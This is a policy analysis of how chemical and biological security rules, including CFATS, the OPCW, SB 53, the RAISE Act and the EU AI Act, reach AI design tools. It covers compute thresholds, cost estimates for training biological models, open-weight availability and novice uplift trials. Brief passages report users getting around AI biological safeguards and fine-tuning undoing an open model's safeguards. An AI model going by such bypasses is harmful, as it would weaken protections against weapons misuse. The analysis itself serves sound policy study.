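In the United States, controls on chemical plants have become much weaker. From 2007, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards required high-risk plants to write a security plan, accept inspections and check the backgrounds of people with access to restricted areas. GAO's *Chemical Security*, a September 2026 report from Congress's audit office, puts the number of high-risk plants at about 3,200, out of some 45,000 that handled hazardous chemicals. The government chose the high-risk plants mainly by the quantity and concentration of dangerous chemicals they held.

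The programme's legal authority expired in July 2023. *So long CFATS for now* (Axios, 2023) reports that the House had voted 409–1 to renew it, but Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage in the Senate. More than three years later, the responsible agency still cannot require plants to report their chemicals or admit inspectors. It offers voluntary help, but less than before. GAO found that the number of active staff working on chemical security fell from 214 to 52 between the 2024 and 2025 fiscal years.

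It is hard to tell how much security the country has lost, because the agency had not assessed the effects when GAO asked and the old programme's data were no longer in a usable form. The programme had checked about 500,000 people against the government's terrorist watchlist and found 13 on it, each of whom had, or wanted, access to a chemical plant. GAO recommended a voluntary replacement for these checks, but the Department of Homeland Security did not agree.

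Even at full strength, the programme would not have covered design work. Its purpose was to protect sites with large chemical stocks from theft, sabotage and attack, so it would never have applied to a three-person company with a laptop and a contract manufacturer.

Rules on buying precursors are patchier. American drug law makes sellers of certain drug-making ingredients keep records and report suspicious orders. The European Union restricts private purchases of some explosives precursors, and Britain requires members of the public to hold a licence for the most dangerous poisons as well. The United States has no such general licence for toxic chemicals. A person can also pay a company to make a molecule to order. According to King's College London, the 2022 paper described this business as "poorly regulated", with few if any checks to stop it from producing new and extremely toxic chemicals.

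### What the OPCW has found about AI

The OPCW's scientific advisers have followed computing in chemistry since at least 2012, and in 2025 a temporary working group spent a year studying AI. It had 15 members from 14 countries, including academics, industry scientists and people from the armed forces. The group published its conclusions in *Artificial Intelligence* (OPCW, March 2026).

The OPCW group says that making a highly toxic chemical used to require practical knowledge gained only through experience, as well as ingredients, specialised equipment and suppliers. Software can now propose a series of reactions that leads to a chosen molecule, suggest reagents and improve the reaction conditions. The group concluded that this lowers the technical barrier and saves time. It based this finding on expert presentations and published research, and the studies it cites are largely reviews and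 descriptions of software. These studies support the claim that the tools help chemists, but they are weaker evidence about how far an untrained person would get.

The OPCW group was also concerned about cloud laboratories, which customers use remotely, and self-driving laboratories, where software chooses the next experiment. It cited a count by RAND, an American research institute, of 15 cloud laboratory organisations. A customer who combines such a service with design software might never buy a precursor or do any lab work by hand, so authorities that monitor purchases of chemicals and equipment would see only part of the activity. The group therefore expects signs of misuse to appear more often in digital records, for example as unusual requests to a synthesis-planning service.

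The OPCW group found that some vendors offer AI tools for planning syntheses with little or no check on who the user is, and that people can run open-source versions on their own machines. So four years after Urbina and his colleagues suggested controlled interfaces, developers have not generally adopted them.

The group made 16 recommendations. Many concern the OPCW's own work, such as processing declarations with AI or training inspectors in simulated plants. Others address misuse. For example, the group wants the OPCW to keep a list of vendors, starting with those that do not verify users, and to make them aware of the Convention. It also wants a list of warning signs that national authorities could use. Because many potentially dangerous chemicals fall outside the current chemical lists, it suggests that the OPCW use AI to look for the gaps.

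None of this binds a software company. The OPCW group acknowledged that the organisation has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, although it could contribute to certification standards. When Hotchkiss and Mousannif (2026) presented the findings in April, in *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*, they described the analysis as purely scientific and left political decisions to the director-general and the member states. The OPCW (2026) also reports every year on its work against terrorism, under a 2017 decision about chemical weapons in the hands of non-state actors. So it has long accepted that individuals and small groups are part of its concern, but it depends on national governments to do anything about them.

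### Purpose, materials or prior review?

For people outside institutions, chemistry's ban has an advantage over research review because it applies to everyone, regardless of who funds the work, and places no burden on honest chemists. It also handles new molecules well, whereas design tools will generate them faster than any list can add them.

The Convention's purpose test works less well as a check on design software, because officials can apply it only when someone's purpose becomes visible. The team behind the 2022 exercise wanted to inform experts on arms control, which is surely a permitted purpose, so nobody had grounds under the Convention to object. Yet a thief could have used the 40,000 candidates in the same way whatever the team intended. A reviewer who considered the result's possible consequences, as DURC committees had to, would at least have asked where the team would keep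 the file and who could open it. Developers of design tools raise the same problem on a larger scale, since their purpose is usually innocent.

Controls on materials are supposed to catch people who misuse a design when they try to make it. In biology, those controls can focus on DNA suppliers, because many designs need DNA. Chemistry has no equivalent ingredient, since chemists start from thousands of ordinary substances or order the finished molecule from a contractor. If checks on contractors are as weak as the 2022 paper suggests, and the government no longer has mandatory security rules for high-risk chemical plants, control of materials is not a very good reason to leave design unregulated.

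Copying DURC review into chemistry would not work well. Companies that develop drugs, pesticides or solvents routinely have to estimate toxicity. A committee that asked whether a project could help somebody find poisons would have to answer yes for much of the industry's work, and a rule tied to federal funding would still miss individuals working at home without it.

It would be more useful to ask only whether a project deliberately aims to generate highly toxic molecules, or to release a model or dataset built for doing so. Most legitimate projects could answer no in a minute. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals would have had to answer yes, and so would the OPCW if it looked for gaps in its own lists. Both have good reasons for the work, but before the software produces any results, somebody should decide who may see them.

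## What must large AI companies do, and does it reach specialised design tools?

Large AI companies must publish how they assess and reduce the most serious risks of their general-purpose models, including the risk of helping someone make a biological or chemical weapon, and must report certain incidents. These duties already apply in California and the European Union, and New York's begin on 1 January 2027. In practice they do not cover specialised design tools, because the laws apply to models that can do many kinds of task and take an enormous amount of computation to train. The leading biological models meet neither condition.

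Lawmakers measure that computation in operations, the additions and multiplications a computer performs during training. The thresholds are powers of ten, so 10^26 operations is ten times as many as 10^25.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the statute, a "frontier model" is a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model is trained on a broad set of data, is designed for general output, and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. Anyone who trains a frontier model is a frontier developer. The fuller duties apply to a "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

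A large frontier developer must publish a framework explaining how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, responds to that risk, uses outside testers and protects unreleased weights from theft. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. For example, the model could give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical or biological weapon. The definition excludes risks from information that anyone could find in much the same form elsewhere.

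SB 53 lets a large AI company choose its own tests and thresholds, and doesn't name any test that a model has to pass. But the company must follow the framework it publishes, and California can fine it for failing to. The company can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. With each new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Normally every three months, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models inside the company.

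Frontier developers of any size must report a "critical safety incident" to that office within 15 days. If someone is in imminent danger, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. An incident involving a weapon counts only if harm has resulted. If a model gave a user expert-level help and the police arrested that user before anyone was hurt, the developer apparently would not have to report it.

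The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just counts as large. Smaller frontier developers must publish basic facts about each release, such as its intended uses, and must not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk, but the fines apply only to large developers. The law also bars frontier developers, whatever their revenue, from retaliating against employees who assess these risks and report a serious danger.

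### New York follows California

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it on 27 March 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original version classified developers by computation instead of revenue and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The amendment lowered these limits to $1 million and $3 million.

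The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes most of its definitions and publication duties from California, including the 10^26 and $500 million tests. Its reporting deadline is shorter than California's, at 72 hours after a developer has good reason to believe that a critical safety incident has occurred.

New York will also require large frontier developers to file a statement with a new office in its Department of Financial Services, renew it every two years, name their main owners and pay a share of the office's costs. Failing to file can cost a developer $1,000 a day. The office can consider adding reporting requirements by regulation, so the duties may grow without another vote in the legislature.

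The RAISE Act exempts accredited New York colleges and universities when they do academic research on AI models. The exemption changes little for their biologists, whose models are far too small and specialised to be frontier models. Illinois has since passed a broadly similar law, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three states by AEI, an American think tank.

### The European Union's lower threshold

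The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold and much higher fines. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider of such a model, meaning the company that places it on the market, must notify the European Commission and evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. The provider must also reduce the risks it finds, secure the model against theft and report serious incidents without undue delay. Providers of general-purpose models must also publish a summary of their training data and keep technical documentation for regulators.

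These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine these providers began a year later. A fine can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore owe up to €600 million, far more than California's $1 million.

The Commission can also place a model below the 10^25 threshold in the systemic-risk tier because of its capabilities or number of users, but only if the model is general-purpose. In *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, an essay from the research organisation GovAI, Halstead thought it unclear whether any biological tool could count as general-purpose. Some of these tools perform many biological tasks, but their range is much narrower than a chatbot's.

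The Commission's July 2025 guidelines make it less likely that the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models cover specialised design tools. As a rule of thumb, the guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A model that produces DNA sequences generates none of these outputs. The Act also exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A university's protein model would probably qualify, but the same model might not if a company sold access to it for commercial work, because its purpose might no longer be solely scientific.

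Under the guidelines, a person who alters somebody else's model also becomes a provider if the alteration uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. If the original figure is unknown, the cutoff is a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a systemic-risk model. Ordinary fine-tuning uses a tiny fraction of that.

SB 53 reaches much the same result in a different way. It counts the operations used in both original training and fine-tuning towards a model's total, but it defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, the threshold amount of computation. Someone who downloads a finished model and adjusts it has used very little. The drafting could be clearer, but it would be odd to attribute the original developer's computation to a student who fine-tunes the model.

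### Washington's voluntary order and unfinished bills

The federal government has added no comparable duties. In November 2026 the Congressional Research Service told Congress that no law gave the federal government broad authority to regulate AI, in general or in the biological sciences.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It sets up a voluntary arrangement for developers of "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count, based on classified tests of their cyber capabilities. Developers may then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The order says that it does not authorise compulsory licences or approval before release. Biological and chemical capabilities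 play no part in the designation, so a model that was excellent at designing proteins but could not hack would not qualify.

Most of the argument in Washington is about pre-emption, or federal law overriding state law. The law firm DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that in December 2025 Trump ordered agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". A president cannot repeal a state law, so the outcome depends on the courts or Congress. A House draft in June 2026 proposed overriding state laws on model development for three years. One safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

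Two of that draft's backers, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, then introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues on 23 July. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) gives the bill's threshold as more than 10^26 operations, which officials could adjust by regulation. Duties would increase with the developer's size. The bill's text (U.S. House of Representatives, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026) defines a measure of spending on AI development, presumably to help sort companies into tiers.

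The FRONTIER Act would require all frontier developers to publish a report on each new model, and the very largest would also have to hire outside verifiers licensed by the Commerce Department. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). That would be a far stronger penalty than California's. But the essay *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the bill would displace the California, New York and Illinois laws without protecting whistleblowers, so employees could still lose their jobs for reporting a danger to the government.

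Senate negotiators have been working on a different draft, which would override state laws, give AI companies a legal duty of care, and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A third group published a plan on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*). None of these proposals is law, and any bill the present Congress has not passed by early January will lapse.

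Replacing the state laws with the FRONTIER Act would matter much less to the users and makers of design tools than the heated debate suggests, because the threshold would still be 10^26 operations.

### What the companies promise

The laws leave companies to decide how much help with a weapon is too much. Companies set these limits in their own frameworks, which define levels of capability and the safeguards each level requires. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because, after testing the model, it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training who wanted such weapons. The safeguards included filters on dangerous requests and tighter security for the model's weights. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar frameworks, and some companies also vet users who want fuller access for biological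 work.

OpenAI published a new governance framework in May 2026 that covers chemical and biological risks, among others, according to the Congressional Research Service. OpenAI also offers up to $50,000 to outsiders who find a general way past ChatGPT's biological safeguards. In June, Anthropic proposed that governments require frontier developers to test their models, reduce catastrophic risks, publish what they find and answer to a public agency.

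These frameworks add the most where the law is vague or has no rule. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that some users had got around its biological safeguards. It described them as working scientists and did not claim they meant harm. SB 53 apparently would not have required Anthropic to report this as a safety incident, because nobody was injured.

SB 53 also lets the state enforce the promises about testing that companies publish in their frameworks. But these promises cover only what the company chose to include, and only its frontier models. A large developer may also make specialised tools, as Google DeepMind did with AlphaMissense, the mutation predictor described earlier. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires the developer's framework to cover them. Under both laws, a company's size matters only if it has trained the kind of model the law covers.

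A design tool can still come under these laws indirectly, when a frontier model operates it as an agent. SB 53 excludes harm from a frontier model combined with other software only if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm". An agent that chose the design program, ran it and ranked the results would surely have contributed, so its developer has a reason to test what the agent can do with such programs as well as what it can write in a chat. Halstead likewise expected the EU's rules to cover future systems that combine a language model with biological tools. But these duties fall on the agent's developer, and the design tool's maker still has none.

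### How far biological models are from the thresholds

A common rule gives a good estimate of the computation needed to train a model. It multiplies the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) by the number of tokens (pieces of data) processed in training, and then by six. The factor is six because each token takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to correct the model afterwards.

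The table applies the rule to three large biological models, using their developers' published figures. xTrimoPGLM-100B and ESM3 are protein models, and Evo 2 is the genome model from the Arc Institute, an American research organisation.

| Model | Parameters × tokens × 6 | Operations | Share of EU threshold (10^25) | Share of California and New York threshold (10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | 100 billion × 1 trillion × 6 | 6 × 10^23 | 6% | 0.6% |
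| ESM3 | 98 billion × 1.8 trillion × 6 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 11% | 1.1% |
| Evo 2 | 40 billion × 9.3 trillion × 6 | 2.2 × 10^24 | 22% | 2.2% |

The estimate for ESM3 agrees with its developers' own figure of 1.07 × 10^24. Evo 2 would have needed about 45 times as much computation to reach the American threshold. Its training took less computation than the 3.3 × 10^24 that the EU's guidelines allow for altering a systemic-risk model of unknown size.

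A successor with twice as many parameters and twice as much data would need four times the computation, about 9 × 10^24 operations. That is just under the EU threshold and less than a tenth of the American one. A somewhat larger successor would pass the EU threshold, but the EU law would cover it only if it counted as general-purpose, and a model that only analyses and generates DNA sequences probably would not. Lowering the thresholds would therefore not bring design tools under these laws unless legislators also changed the definitions of "foundation model" and "general-purpose".

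The United States briefly had a lower reporting threshold for biological models. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the government if they trained a model primarily on biological sequence data with more than 10^23 operations, compared with 10^26 for other models. Developers had to describe their plans, their efforts to find dangerous capabilities and their protection against theft, but the order did not stop them from releasing any model. President Trump rescinded it in January 2025.

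All three models in the table exceed the 10^23 threshold, Evo 2 by a factor of about 22. Halstead, who wrote while the order was in force and before Evo 2 existed, knew of only three models that appeared to pass it (xTrimoPGLM-100B, ESM3 and Galactica). Galactica may not have counted, because it learned mainly from scientific papers and the threshold applied only to models trained primarily on biological sequences.

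### Why computation is a weaker guide for design tools

The amount of computation used to train a language model is a fairly good guide to its abilities. Developers train these models in broadly similar ways on broadly similar text, so a model trained with a hundred times the computation can usually do more of everything, including the abilities that worry regulators. Computation is also a practical measure because developers know roughly how much they will use before training starts, when the model's abilities can't yet be tested.

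Biological tools differ much more from one another. Halstead therefore expected computation to be less reliably related to risk, though he treated the strength of the relationship as an open question. A model trained on the genomes of every known grass might use far more computation than one that predicts how poisonous a molecule is, but the toxicity model would be more useful to a poisoner. Training data also affects risk. Evo 2's developers left out viruses that infect humans, animals and plants, which lowered the model's risk but barely changed its computation.

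AlphaFold 2, the protein-structure model whose developers shared a Nobel Prize in 2024, shows how much a small model can do. The research group Epoch AI estimates that its training took only about 3 × 10^21 operations, roughly 700 times fewer than Evo 2's and 30 times fewer than even the 2023 order's biological threshold. AlphaFold 2 only predicts structures, so it is not an example of a dangerous model, but it suggests that a threshold low enough to include every important biological model would also include a great many harmless ones.

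The same is true in chemistry. None of these laws would have applied to the software behind Collaborations Pharmaceuticals' demonstration at any plausible threshold.

### Should small firms be exempt?

The exemption for small firms is deliberate. California's legislature wanted to track the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, likewise said that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). A professor with four students would have to give up much of their research to write a safety framework, file quarterly summaries and hire outside evaluators.

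Cost is part of the argument. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs perhaps 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training. At two dollars an hour per chip, 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million, and training Evo 2 would cost about $3 million. A compliance team is a minor expense for a company that can spend $140 million on training, but it could take up a large part of the budget of a group that can just afford $3 million.

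Another reason to focus on large companies is specific to general-purpose models. If the largest models acquire dangerous abilities first, a law that covers only a handful of companies can give the government early warning. Smaller developers will catch up, but by then the government should know what to look for.

That reasoning is sound for chatbots but not for design tools, where the first dangerous ability may appear in a modest model from a laboratory that no AI regulator has heard of. Halstead notes that these tools are fairly cheap to build and that their developers work in many institutions and countries. The California legislature partly acknowledged this in the statute, finding that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

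Revenue is an especially odd measure of hazard. Suppose a start-up has raised $2 billion from investors, had $40 million in revenue last year and trained a chatbot with 2 × 10^26 operations. Under SB 53 it is a frontier developer but not a large one, so it needs no safety framework and faces none of the fines. An older company with an identical model and $600 million in sales from office software must meet all the law's requirements and can be fined for breaking them.

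A better criterion would be what a model can do. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard study of AI and biological security, calls for federal rules based on thresholds for both computation and biological capability. The rules would also cover automated laboratories and require testing before release. Capability would suit design tools much better than size as a criterion, but someone has to establish what each tool can do. With a chatbot, testers can mostly check whether it repeats dangerous knowledge that experts already have. Halstead warns that testing a design tool the same way could produce new dangerous knowledge, and that confirming it might take a risky experiment.

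He proposes that governments begin by reviewing what developers and other scientists have already published about each tool. This review would be slower and less certain than applying a threshold based on computing operations, and it would happen after release. But it would at least consider evidence about the tool itself, and governments would do most of the work instead of small laboratories.

California's next review is unlikely to move in this direction. By 1 January 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". Under the statute, these definitions must stay focused on the most advanced foundation models and on well-resourced companies. The department does not have to review the definition of "foundation model", which keeps design tools out.

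## What can one person or a small group do with design tools?

A small academic group can build a good design tool, and one person who can program can alter or run a published one. Making what the tool proposes is much harder. In the largest laboratory trial so far, beginners with AI models were no more likely to finish the work than beginners with only the internet. But the trial used models from mid-2025, and wrong advice was part of what held people back. Newer models no longer give some of that advice.

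### Who makes the tools

In September 2025 RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published an index that ranks AI tools for biology by their potential for misuse. Zakaria (2026) explains the method in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*. The team collected 1,131 tools in eight categories, mostly from scientific papers, and cut the list to 367 that might have leading capabilities. It then chose 57 of those to cover a wide variety of tasks and designs. The team scored each tool on how much its abilities might help with misuse and on how mature and available it was, then combined the scores.

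RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of 57 tools red, meaning high concern, and 15 amber, meaning they should be reviewed case by case. The other 29 needed no immediate action. More than 60% of the red tools, or at least eight of the 13, are open source.

The team picked the 57 tools for variety, so the 23% rated red may not hold for all design tools. The 13 red tools are also not a complete list, because the team did not score the other thousand or so. The team scored the tools by reviewing them, without trying to misuse them, and Zakaria presents the index as a way to choose which ones deserve that closer testing.

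Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues point out in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the index does not name the tools it assessed. That is sensible, because a public list would help people who want to misuse the tools choose among them. But it also means that a professor whose tool is rated red can't learn this from the published index.

RAND is building a successor, the Risk Index Observatory, that may help with this. It will eventually search the web for new tools, screen them with a language model and pass the worrying ones to experts. The public will see summaries, and trusted government users will see the details. Developers will be able to enter a model's characteristics and release plans into a calculator that estimates the risk and suggests voluntary safeguards. RAND stresses that the result will not be a safety certificate, though it would still be more than most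 academic groups have now.

Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models released since September 2024, the vast majority of them made by universities. Companies were far more prominent among the 72 models that Epoch AI considered notable, but that group includes the general-purpose models behind the leading chatbots. Epoch AI found the models by searching for papers, so it could see little of what drug companies build for themselves.

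About 58% of the models come with the code needed to run them, 46% with their training data and 23% with open weights. Only 3.8% are limited to an interface that the developer controls. Someone with the code and data but not the weights would have to repeat the training, which is not much of an obstacle for a small model.

Epoch AI found a documented safeguard of any kind in only 3.2% of the models, and more than half of those were leading general-purpose models. Among all the other models, 1.4%, or roughly 17, had one. The overall share has hardly changed since an earlier Epoch AI count, which found safeguards in fewer than 3% of biological models.

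The lack of safeguards probably doesn't matter for most of these models. A tool that predicts how well a drug dissolves, for example, doesn't need a filter. But safeguards are very important for the few tools that could help someone do serious harm, and the percentage of all models that have safeguards doesn't measure how well those few are protected.

### Building and altering a model

Academic groups seldom publish what a model cost to train, but Epoch AI gives a range for the few biological models whose training computation is known. The smallest took about 10^17 operations, which Epoch AI equates to running one graphics chip for a day. The largest took around 10^24, at a cost it estimates in the high millions of dollars.

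Estimates based on current rental prices are lower. Training a model with 100 million parameters, an ordinary size in this field, on 10 billion tokens would take about 6 × 10^18 operations. On one H100 chip rented at $2 an hour, that would take about four hours and cost $8. The computation to train AlphaFold 2 would cost about $4,000, and a run of 10^24 operations would cost about $1.4 million.

Real projects cost more because many biological models use chips less efficiently and developers train several versions before keeping one. Developers also have to pay staff. But a single research grant could cover the computation for most design tools, and a student's savings could cover it for the smaller ones.

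The data are often free as well. The most common source in Epoch AI's count is the Protein Data Bank, a public collection of protein structures used by 159 of the models. Epoch AI thinks progress depends more on the amount and quality of data than on computation. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* (Aharony, 2026) notes that larger biological models do not consistently outperform smaller ones. So a small group with an unusually good dataset might beat a rich company, but it would still need someone who understands both machine learning and biology.

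Altering an existing model takes fewer resources than training a new one. In Epoch AI's count, 253 models, about a fifth of the total, are fine-tuned versions of earlier ones, and 58 of those are based on ESM-2, a family of protein models.

Such reuse helps honest work, but it weakens any protection built into an open model. Epoch AI notes that further training on suitable data can restore an ability that a developer tried to keep out by removing sensitive data. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude more generally in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards. Developers can at most hope to make the safeguards laborious to remove.

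Someone who alters a model has to find out whether the change worked, because a fine-tuned model will produce candidates whether or not they are any good. A university group can have a nearby laboratory test twenty of them, but a hobbyist can only compare them with the output of other programs.

### Agents that operate the tools

AI agents can do much of the skilled work of running a published tool. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes two dangers in its July 2026 brief. Agents may lower the barriers to entry by letting people with less training use existing tools. They may also raise the ceiling of harm by helping skilled people design things they could not have designed before.

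The Frontier Model Forum cites a RAND test from June 2026 in which agents could already choose and operate several biological tools at a basic level. It also expects some non-experts to use agents to build new tools for narrow tasks, or to approximate a restricted tool from published papers. Someone who can't program could then ask an agent to build a tool, so the distinction between building and using one would start to blur. A second RAND study, from July, suggests that safeguards inside individual tools are unlikely to be enough when an agent runs the tools.

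Most of the brief is about what agents might do, and much of it comes from discussions with experts, including staff of the Forum's member companies. Choosing and starting the right program is also far from obtaining a working design. Still, the tests involve agents already available. Harvard's Belfer Center likewise considers lower barriers the most immediate misuse risk.

A laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University has also connected agents to automated equipment. Its system, AutoDNA, turns a request in ordinary language into a molecular biology experiment and runs it, according to Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*. But people built and configured the laboratory, prepared the reagents, restocked supplies, dealt with some equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. The demonstrations used only DNA and similar molecules, with no living cells or animals.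 Turner concludes that they do not establish what a novice could do. They suggest, however, that the user needs less expertise if somebody else has already built it into the laboratory.

### Beginners at a computer

Two controlled studies measured how much AI helps beginners with biology. Both mainly tested general-purpose models, so they are indirect evidence about design tools. They are better evidence about the steps before and after design, such as planning the work and carrying it out.

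In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult problems from eight sets of biology tasks. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks with only the internet. Another 47 people, who had science or engineering backgrounds and could program, mostly did one long task each, with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

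The novices were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as without it (uncertainty range 2.63 to 6.87). For four of the task sets, the team also had scores from experts who used the internet but no AI, and the novices with AI beat the experts on three. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

The effect is probably too large to be due to chance, but the comparison with experts is weaker than it sounds. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, and the novices may have had longer. Ten people produced all the written and multiple-choice answers. Some participants had experience testing language models, and a few found some of the questions online.

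The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that people were not getting the models' best performance. It also means that the novices sometimes had a correct answer available and did not use it, which becomes a serious problem when the next step is laboratory work.

### Beginners in a laboratory

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that by early 2025 one general-purpose model had outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. That summer, a research group called Active Site ran a trial to find out whether such a model could help a beginner do the physical work.

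For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and to leading AI models with the companies' safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks, participants came to a laboratory in Massachusetts for four hours a day and worked through five tasks without a teacher. The tasks stood in for the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, and ranged from measuring small volumes of liquid to growing cells and producing a virus used in gene therapy.

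Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. At growing cells, 68.8% of AI users succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, but this difference could also be due to chance.

The results showed signs of a modest benefit. Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. When they pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, AI appeared to multiply the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would be a hindrance, to 2.62. So the trial is good evidence against a very large average effect from those models, but it can't rule out a doubling.

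The team had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks, and had recruited enough people to detect a difference of that size. Because so few finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. A panel of specialists and experienced forecasters was also too optimistic, predicting 12% and 27%.

The trial was easier than a real project in some ways. Participants did not have to buy materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into one continuous process, and the organisers had simplified some of the tasks. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members sell AI models, helped to pay for the work but had no authority over the design. The funding gives little reason to doubt the result, because the judges did not know which group a sample came from and the team had registered its main measure of success in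 advance.

### Why the two studies disagree

One explanation is that answering questions and doing laboratory work require different skills. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because a video can show what a healthy dish of cells looks like. Mistakes also build up over a long procedure. Someone who gets each step right nine times out of ten will complete a ten-step procedure without a mistake only about a third of the time.

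Hong and colleagues also suggest that beginners could not tell good advice from bad. In most biology tests, experts write the questions in technical language and include the relevant details. A beginner may leave out a relevant detail, then accept a plausible answer to the wrong question. People who used the AI models more did not do better at growing cells, and the AI group's opinion of the models fell over the weeks.

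In November 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) changed the interpretation of the results by re-examining the AI conversations and laboratory notebooks from the task in which participants had to join pieces of DNA. Participants first had to choose the right pieces from a list, which is purely a computer task. The original analysis recorded 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them finished the task, so the rest seemed to have failed at the physical lab work.

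But many of the 56 had asked for several pieces and then used the wrong ones. By their last attempt, only 29 people had both the right pieces and a method that could work. The 12 successes are 41% of those 29, compared with 21% of all 56. The models had often given incorrect advice at this stage, and they did worse when the question was vague.

If everyone who requested materials had received correct advice and then succeeded at the same rate, about 25 people would have finished that task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. Even so, it weakens the argument that manual skill was the main obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered and handle poor questions better. They expect a new trial to show a larger benefit. Until someone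 runs one, the 2025 result is little reassurance about current models, because it measured older ones.

### How much protection is left?

Sceptics argue that producing a design is the easy part. Phages are a helpful test because researchers can build them safely. Aharony reports that when scientists synthesised 285 phage genomes designed by an AI model, 16 worked, a failure rate of 94%. That is an excellent result for an expert laboratory, which can build and test all 285 in one project, but the same success rate would be very poor for someone who could try only three designs.

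Aharony accepts that design models may add little to the risk of a catastrophe if equipment, experimentation and practical skill remain obstacles. She also points out that very few people have directly measured the models' security-relevant abilities. The sceptics could therefore be right about today's tools, but neither they nor their critics have much data.

How long skill will remain a barrier depends on the skill. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, estimate that basic manual techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without it. They estimate that learning to follow a whole procedure takes weeks to months, and learning to work out why an experiment has failed in an undocumented way takes years. They argue that biosecurity specialists treat all these skills as one large barrier, when some are quite easy to learn.

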